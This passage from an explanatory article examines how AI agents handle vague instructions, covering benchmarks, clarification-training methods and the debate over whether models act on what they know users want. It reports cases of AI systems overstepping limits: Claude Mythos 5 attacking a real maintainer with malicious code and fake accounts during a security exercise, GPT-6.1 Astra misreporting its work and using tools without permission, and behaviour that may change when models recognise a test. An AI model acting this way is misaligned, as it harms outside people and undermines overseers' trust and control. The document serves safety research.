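| Axis | Clearest or safest instruction | Vaguest or riskiest instruction |
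|---|---|---|
| Target certainty | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Intent clarity | 50.9% | 29.4% |
| Blast radius | 42.4% | 43.0% |

The most important factor was whether the agent could tell which object the user meant. An agent can often recover from a vague verb if only one object fits, but when several fit, the agents tended to pick a plausible one and act on it.

The result for blast radius is more worrying. Under the rule for asking, an agent should be more cautious when a mistake could do more damage, but these agents acted in 65.5 percent of runs on contained systems and 64.0 percent of runs on shared ones. They asked more questions when the target was less certain, but about the same number regardless of the possible damage.

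How often the models asked the user also varied, from 1.7 percent of runs for DeepSeek-v4 to 44.5 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code. The rate depended on the harness too. The same small OpenAI model asked in 31.8 percent of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness and 10.5 percent in the OpenCode harness. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user. Most of these models were small or are now old, so the rates may not hold for the strongest current ones.

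### What missing information costs

Pu and colleagues measured how much asking questions makes up for missing information. They took tasks that agents could already do, deleted one or two pieces of information from the instructions, and ran the agents with and without a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The figures below are for 100 altered tasks from MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many different tools. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in three attempts.

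| Model | Full instructions | Information missing | Missing, with questions allowed | Questions per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 0.5 |

The first three models recovered more than half of the loss by asking questions, but none got back to its original score. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, though GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions. The drop was this large partly because half of the tasks the researchers chose were ones that agents had always failed without the missing detail. Scores would probably drop less on everyday requests.

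Replacing a detail in an instruction with a vague phrase such as "the file" was sometimes worse than deleting it. The vague phrase often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, while a complete gap was sometimes easier for them to notice.

Models ask fewer questions when told that the user doesn't want to be interrupted. In 300 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when the prompt described the user as waiting to answer, and 124 when it described a busy executive who should not be disturbed over minor details. Asking questions raised its score for partial progress by 25.6 points in the first case and 16.7 in the second.

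Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, separated the kinds of information a request can lack. They gave 48 tasks to every combination of five models and four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in all. Sometimes the instructions were complete. In other runs they left out or blurred the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (such as which files the agent must not open). To succeed, an agent had to finish the task and also respect the constraints. These are the results when the information was missing altogether:

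| What was missing | Finished the task | Succeeded | Estimated success if users had answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Nobody replied to the agents' questions in this experiment. For the last column, whenever an agent asked a question, the researchers replaced that run's result with the same agent's average on the complete instructions. The estimates therefore assume that one reply would have supplied all the missing information.

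An agent without a goal gets stuck and has a reason to ask, but an agent that hasn't been told about a rule can break it without noticing and still finish the job, so nothing prompts it to ask. Letting agents ask questions would recover only about three points of the resulting loss, because they so rarely asked. Marking agents down for breaking rules that nobody had told them is a little harsh, but users do leave such rules out.

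Of the five models, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did best when the instructions were complete but came fourth and fifth on average when something was missing or unclear.

### Well-cited answers to a different question

Research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations, give users even fewer signs that something went wrong. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) began with three junior researchers who had used such an agent for two weeks, rewording their questions until they were satisfied. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information missing from the first, usually a limit on the scope, a technical term or a preference about the answer.

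Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from existing test questions and gave them to three agents. They sorted the responses by whether the agent asked for clarification, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of noticing the gap. On one set of 499 questions with all three kinds of information removed where present, the results were:

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Noticed nothing |
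|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

The agents' scores for meeting the original question's requirements fell by 60 to 65 percent. Some of that drop was unavoidable because the requirements included details the agents never received. But where the researchers could check citations, the share that supported the agents' claims did not fall significantly. One full question was about using an inhaled drug to stop bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the researchers left out the operation, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood. Its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42, though a reader who checked the references would have found nothing obviously wrong with them.

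### Why models seldom ask

Instruction-tuning data consist largely of single exchanges in which a response fulfils a request. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, argue that language models therefore learn mainly to answer and get little guidance on when to ask a question. They did not measure this, and other evidence suggests that it only partly explains why models guess instead of asking. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tuned a model with 7 billion weights on about 1,300 example conversations that demonstrated clarification, but the tuned model still never asked a question on their main test.

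Preference feedback can make a model even less likely to ask, because a rater who compares two single responses doesn't see the better answer that a question would have led to. Suppose one response cancels Okoro's meeting, the other asks which Sam the user means, and 70 percent of raters prefer the cancellation because it matches their own reading of the request. As in the example of the two typos, training exaggerates the majority's preference. With β again at 0.25, it multiplies the odds of cancelling without asking by (7/3)⁴, or about 30. A model that asked half the time before training would then ask about 3 percent of the time. These figures are invented, and raters who follow a guide that values clarification would shrink or even reverse the effect.

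Tests that count only completed tasks also favour going ahead, since asking the user a question earns no more credit than answering "I don't know" on a test of facts. In UnderSpecBench, DeepSeek-v4 did exactly the right thing in 36.8 percent of runs, more than any of the other four pairings, but it also crossed boundaries most often, in 46.3 percent. It would rank first on a test that counted only correct completions. Ji and colleagues believe that rewarding completion in training selects for this readiness to act, though they did not test that.

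### Rewarding the information a question obtains

Models prompted to ask clarifying questions often ask bad ones. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount" when the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model prompted to clarify asked, "Could you provide more context?" The simulated user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. Their trained model, CIGAsk, asked which period the user meant and then gave the right figure.

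CIGAsk learns what to ask from a reward for each reply it obtains:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

A frozen copy of the model computes the probability of the correct answer before and after the user's reply, so the reward doesn't shift as the model changes. When the changing model computed these probabilities instead, it asked for clarification on only 23.3 percent of the ambiguous questions. If the reply "as of December 31, 2019" raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.9, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. A reply that only repeats the request produces almost no gain.

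A separate reward teaches the model when to ask for clarification. The model gains 0.3 points for asking when a question is ambiguous and loses 0.3 for failing to ask. When a question is clear, it loses 0.3 for asking and gets no bonus for answering directly.

The trained model asked for clarification on 87.3 percent of the ambiguous financial questions. Its answers scored 0.795 on a 0-to-1 measure of word overlap with the correct answers. The same model without this training scored 0.312 when it answered directly and 0.177 when it had to ask something every time. Reinforcement learning with neither of the two rewards reached 0.683, so much of the improvement did not come from asking.

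CIGAsk also asked needlessly about 26.0 percent of the clear questions. Only about 16 percent of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so for every 100 questions, the model would request clarification on roughly 14 that need it and 22 that don't. Roughly three in five of its requests are therefore unnecessary. If each request takes the user a minute, asking saves time overall only when resolving an ambiguity saves more than about two and a half minutes.

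Training took about 22 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips. It also required a label marking each example as ambiguous or unambiguous, and a simulated user who always knew the intended question. Real users may give vague replies or not know what they want.

Deng and colleagues used a similar reward to train a separate small model that asks questions on an agent's behalf in customer-service tasks. Before training, it intervened 4.2 times per task and slightly lowered the success rate, from 15.4 percent without clarification to 14.9 percent. After training, it intervened 1.3 times and success rose to 17.8 percent. Across five agents, the average gain was 3.7 percent, with only 0.3 extra steps. The benefit is small, but it shows that asking fewer, better questions can help more than asking often.

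### Rewarding the difference an answer makes

A question can be informative and still useless. Suppose an assistant has to choose between two flights run by the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but wouldn't help with the choice. Asking when they need to arrive would. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, therefore train a model on how much a question improves the outcome of the task:

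value of a question = average score after asking − average score after going ahead

Researchers estimate the value of a question by continuing a conversation several times from the same point, with the agent asking the question in some continuations and proceeding without it in others. If the agent books a suitable flight 80 percent of the time after asking about arrival and 50 percent of the time otherwise, the question's value is 0.3. Asking about airlines would barely change the success rate, so its value would be about zero, or negative if the test subtracts points for taking the user's time.

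The agent applies the rule for asking with a small added network that learns to predict these values. It asks its best question only if the predicted value is above zero. The predictions need updating during training because the agent gains more from asking as it gets better at using answers, and less as it gets better at working alone.

With a Qwen3 model of 4 billion weights, CLEAT had the highest average score of the methods tested in each of ten settings, although some margins were small. On travel planning, it scored 63.7 percent, compared with 50.5 percent for the best alternative and 26.7 percent for the untrained model. CLEAT also uses the predicted values during training to help choose which questions to try. Replacing them with a measure of information gained lowered success on airline customer service from 35.0 to 23.3 percent.

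In the same experiment, training a model to ask helped more than making it over three times larger. On judging whether an instruction lacked necessary information, Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights scored 65.7, 67.0 and 70.1 percent without CLEAT training. The 4-billion-weight model trained with CLEAT scored 84.0 percent, and it beat the 14-billion-weight model without that training in seven of the ten settings.

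On requests with missing information, the trained model answered 48.4 percent correctly but clarified every missing point in only 34.9 percent. CLEAT can choose only from a short list of possible questions, and it depends on replaying the same conversation repeatedly, which is impractical with a live user. The tests also used simulated users.

### Stating an assumption or keeping the action reversible

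An assistant can also choose the most likely interpretation and state it, for example, "I've taken Sam to mean Sam Okoro." The user reads one extra sentence instead of being interrupted by a question, and can spot a wrong guess that might otherwise go unnoticed. This works best when the output is short and easy to redo. Someone who finds a wrong assumption in a long research report has to reword the request and wait for another report.

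In three of the four conditions that Wen and colleagues tested, research agents lost more quality when they stated an assumption than when they didn't notice that information was missing. The researchers suggest that the gaps agents noticed were more serious, while many unnoticed gaps were small enough to fill with a plausible guess. If so, stating assumptions need not have caused the greater loss. The result still suggests that agents sometimes went ahead when asking a question would have served the user better.

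When a request has only two or three readings, the assistant can sometimes answer them all. A reply that gave the tax figures for both 2018 and 2019, clearly labelled, would have helped the user without the assistant having to ask which year they meant. This doesn't work for cancelling a meeting, because carrying out both readings guarantees a mistake.

When the request is for an action, an assistant can instead make mistakes easy to undo. It can hold the cancellation notices for ten minutes, move a file to a recycle bin rather than delete it, or save an email as a draft. In the example of Okoro and Reyes, this reduced the expected loss from nine minutes to 0.6, but only because the user caught the mistake in time. If users catch half of these mistakes in time, the average mistake wastes 16 minutes, the expected loss is 4.8 minutes, and asking is better again.

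Users may not look closely at what they approve. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that people using Claude Code approve 93 percent of its permission requests. Most of those requests may well have been fine, but Anthropic has described approval fatigue as a problem. When a model asks permission for every step, users have less attention left for the important ones.

One way to save that attention is to let an agent look things up freely and to check only the actions that change something. ProvenanceGuard, a program she and colleagues built, does this. Before an agent sends an email, edits a file or transfers money, the program uses a language model to check whether the request or earlier results support the choice of tool and its details. It then has the model check whether any other action would fit the request equally well, without showing it the proposed action, so that the model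 doesn't just justify that action. If the user says "handle it" about a payment request, both paying and declining would fit, so the program blocks the payment.

On a set of runs in which agents had mostly acted on incomplete requests, ProvenanceGuard let through 2.1 percent of the unjustified actions, averaged over 11 models. The same models let through 44.3 percent when asked directly whether each action matched the user's intent. On a second set, made up of workplace tasks, ProvenanceGuard let through 18.7 percent and also intervened in 13.0 percent of the runs in which the agent had done the task correctly.

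Some actions are hard to contain even when the agent identifies the right target. In UnderSpecBench, agents did more than the task required in 59.8 percent of runs on tasks that controlled software releases and network traffic, and in 77.2 percent of runs on tasks that managed infrastructure and monitoring. The rate was at most 37.6 percent on the other kinds of task. Changing a setting in a shared system can affect every service that depends on it, and Ji and colleagues recommend keeping a person involved in such changes.

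## Knowing what a user wants and acting on it

An agent that oversteps may have misread the request, or it may have read it correctly and gone ahead anyway. People use "understanding intent" for two abilities. One is representing what the user wants well enough to answer questions about it. The other is acting on what the user wants, even when something else would finish the task sooner.

Suppose a user tells an office assistant, "Find a room for Thursday's project meeting." Every room is taken, but the assistant can edit the calendar, so it deletes another team's booking. If someone asks the same model whether the user would want this, it answers no. Better intent inference wouldn't prevent the deletion, because the model already infers correctly that the user wouldn't want it.

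A simplified rule shows why. Suppose an assistant goes ahead with an action whenever:

G > w × p × H

The assistant deletes the booking if G > w × p × H, where G is how much the deletion advances the task, p is the assistant's estimate of the probability that the user would object, H is how bad the deletion would be if the user did object, and w is the weight that training has given to such objections. If G is 1, H is 10 and w is 1, the assistant holds back once p reaches 10 percent. If w is instead 0.05, w × p × H never exceeds 0.5, so the assistant deletes the booking even when it is certain that the user would object. Learning more about the user makes p more accurate but doesn't change w.

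Language models don't apply such a rule explicitly, but training affects both their estimates of what people want and how much those estimates influence their actions. Sycophancy can be a mild case of low w when a model that could identify a user's mistake endorses it because raters preferred agreement.

### The genie and the broom

Writers on AI safety were arguing about this difference long before ChatGPT. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a device that grants wishes exactly as specified. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre, and the device throws her out of the building. It doesn't help to add a button that the user presses if they regret a wish and tell the device to avoid outcomes where it is pressed, because a burning beam flattens the user before they can reach the button.

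Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe. In a 2017 talk, his colleague Nate Soares used a similar example from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom keeps pouring until the room floods. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and explained that Mickey's instruction left out other things he cared about.

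Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 had made part of this worry look exaggerated. He separated three problems:

1. Getting an AI to understand human values.
2. Obtaining a usable statement of those values, such as a function that tells people how good any outcome is. MIRI called this the value identification problem.
3. Getting an AI to care about maximising that function.

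An AI that understands human values might still lie about them or say nothing, so solving the first problem doesn't solve the second. But GPT-4 answered ethical questions sensibly and generally did what users intended rather than what they literally said. Barnett expected later models to judge outcomes about as well as an average person, which he thought was good enough to solve the second problem. He pointed out that MIRI had described this problem as hard. Soares, for instance, wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

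Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values. He also did not claim that MIRI had expected advanced AI to be unable to understand them, though many readers thought he had.

Yudkowsky replied in the discussion of Barnett's post that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He said the complexity of wishes mattered because all of it had to get into the system's preferences, not just its predictions. He compared progress on prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would help only if someone could solve the main problem.

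Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, had made a related argument in a 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. He argued that programmers have to write a system's goals before it is intelligent enough to help them, and that they don't fully understand human values themselves. Once the system understands what they meant, it still pursues the goals they wrote. Barnett took the essay as evidence for his own side, reasoning that the genie cares about its written objective and ignores only the intention behind it, so writing a good objective must have been part of the difficulty.

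### Whether training can correct a goal

In the same discussion, Bensinger explained why he expected preferences to be harder to get right than beliefs. Reality "bites back" when a system has false beliefs, since the faulty reasoning behind them will usually cause errors in other subjects too. But a system with the wrong goal can be just as good at physics or economics as one with the right goal.

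He gave the example of developers who want a system to make as much diamond as possible. Suppose it instead acquires the goal of calculating digits of pi, and believes that making diamonds will serve that goal. It then behaves exactly like the system the developers wanted, so training doesn't favour one over the other.

A commenter, 1a3orn, replied that developers decide what training penalises. If half of the training examples reward good conduct, bad conduct raises the loss just as a factual error does. Preference feedback depends on this, and such feedback has clearly changed how models behave. The reply is convincing against the claim that nothing corrects a model's goals, but it doesn't fully address the diamond example, in which the wrong goal produces the right conduct throughout training.

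Others argued about whether a model that can judge outcomes would help control a more powerful system. One critic pointed out that a short program could phone a random person and ask what is good, and that nobody considers this progress on alignment. A defender of Barnett answered that the person would be slower than the system and know less about its situation, whereas developers could build a language model into the system and give the model the same information the system has. That would improve the advice but would not ensure that the system followed it.

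### Concessions and possible tests

Barnett conceded that GPT-4 had not completely solved value identification. A year later he wrote that his wording had been careless and that he had been wrong to frame the post as a reply to MIRI. He restated his claim, saying that language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them, unlike the systems in the old thought experiments, which followed a flawed instruction to its logical extreme.

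Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early, and he thought MIRI should have put more emphasis on the problem of getting a system to adopt the intended goal. Yudkowsky called the possibility that advanced AI would centre on language models "a small update in favor of alignment success", because people might be able to make readable sentences an essential part of how such a system thinks. He considered the rise of deep learning a much larger change for the worse, because its workings are opaque.

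Part of the dispute is about what MIRI's writers meant years ago, which no experiment can settle. Experiments can test whether a model that knows what people want acts on that knowledge. Correct answers to ethical questions show only that it has the knowledge. Good behaviour on easy tasks shows little more, because a model whose only goal is to finish the task has no reason to misbehave when a permitted method works.

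A better test is to give a model a hard task that is easier to finish by crossing a limit, then compare its actions with its answers to questions about the same situation. If they match, even when there is no sign of a test, that supports Barnett's optimism about systems of this kind. If the answers are right but the actions are wrong, the model's knowledge isn't controlling its behaviour.

Even a good result would not answer an objection from another commenter, Vojta Kovarik. Kovarik accepted that current models care about people's preferences, but asked whether they would still do so when they were much more powerful and worked alone for long periods.

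### Right answers and wrong actions

An accident in July 2026 led to an experiment much like this. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

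In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. The model had described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise, which suggested it might have misunderstood the situation.

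In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation. They took the model's summary of its work from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. Then they let the model continue, using a simulator to supply the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

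With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every observed run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs.

The model therefore usually acted differently when given the explicit prohibition, whereas the facts changed only what it said. This is a poor result for intent inference because users leave most limits unstated and rely on an assistant to work them out. The three remaining runs are also troubling, although the prohibition was in the model's notes and might have had more effect if it had come from the user.

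Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question they were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models, all from Anthropic.

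### Reasoning towards a convenient conclusion

Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave such justifications more often than any other model in the comparison.

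The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect it comes from training that favours finishing tasks, though they acknowledge that their evidence for the cause is indirect. Anthropic found similar problems when it investigated its own incidents. Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and was sometimes willing to take harmful actions while narrowly pursuing a task.

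This makes knowing and acting harder to separate, because pursuing a task seems to affect what a model concludes. It also weakens Bensinger's claim that reality corrects false beliefs, since training may strengthen a false belief that lets a model complete a task and earn a reward.

Barnett wrote in 2023 that he did not expect near-future systems to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron or at any similar task. Mythos 5 behaved rather like the broom, pursuing its assigned task past limits that the people who set it took for granted. The incident is evidence against his prediction, but not against his claim that models usually do what users mean. It also differs from the case that most worries MIRI, in which a system has an unrelated goal. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was probably trying to complete the exercise.

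The evidence comes only from security exercises, and much of it is the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they reached their decisions. That reasoning mentioned real-world harm in 11 to 57 percent of attacks, depending on the model. In some of the failures, the models may therefore not have considered real-world harm at all, rather than considering it and continuing anyway.

### Why newer models behaved better

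Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, never continued the attack in the replayed incident. Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 other simulated exercises and measured how often each attempted the final step of an attack on an outsider. They classified the main reason the models gave in their reasoning when they stopped short:

| Model | Attempted the final step | Main reason for stopping |
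|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The drop from 60 percent for Mythos 5 to 0.3 percent for its successor is the best evidence that later training can make a model act on its judgments. The 0 percent for GPT-5.5 is less reassuring, because a model that stops when an attack looks too difficult may go ahead with one that looks easy.

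The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their alignment, whereas Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 percent of runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. A model that behaves well because it has noticed a test might behave differently in actual use.

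Another reason GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret is that in 89 percent of runs, the model stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated. Attacking was still outside its instructions, but an attack by a model that believes nobody is at risk doesn't show that it would harm a real person.

Other tests have found much lower rates of misconduct. UK AISI measured how often models continued attempts at sabotage and found rates of 7 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, 4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and zero for Claude Opus 4.7. UK AISI urges caution about these results too, partly because models increasingly recognise evaluations.

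### The model OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that the model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was worse than its predecessor at being honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would go ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used external tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

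Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The case shows that a model can get better at finishing tasks while getting worse at staying within their limits, and that a developer can detect this before release and act on it.

The published accounts don't show whether GPT-6.1 Astra knew that it lacked permission. If it assumed that users would approve, it made the same kind of mistake as agents that guess at an ambiguous request, and inferring intent better or asking more questions might have helped. If it would have predicted, when asked, that users would object, its problem was closer to that of Mythos 5. The false reports are harder to attribute to a misreading of what users wanted, since hardly anyone wants an assistant to misreport what it did.
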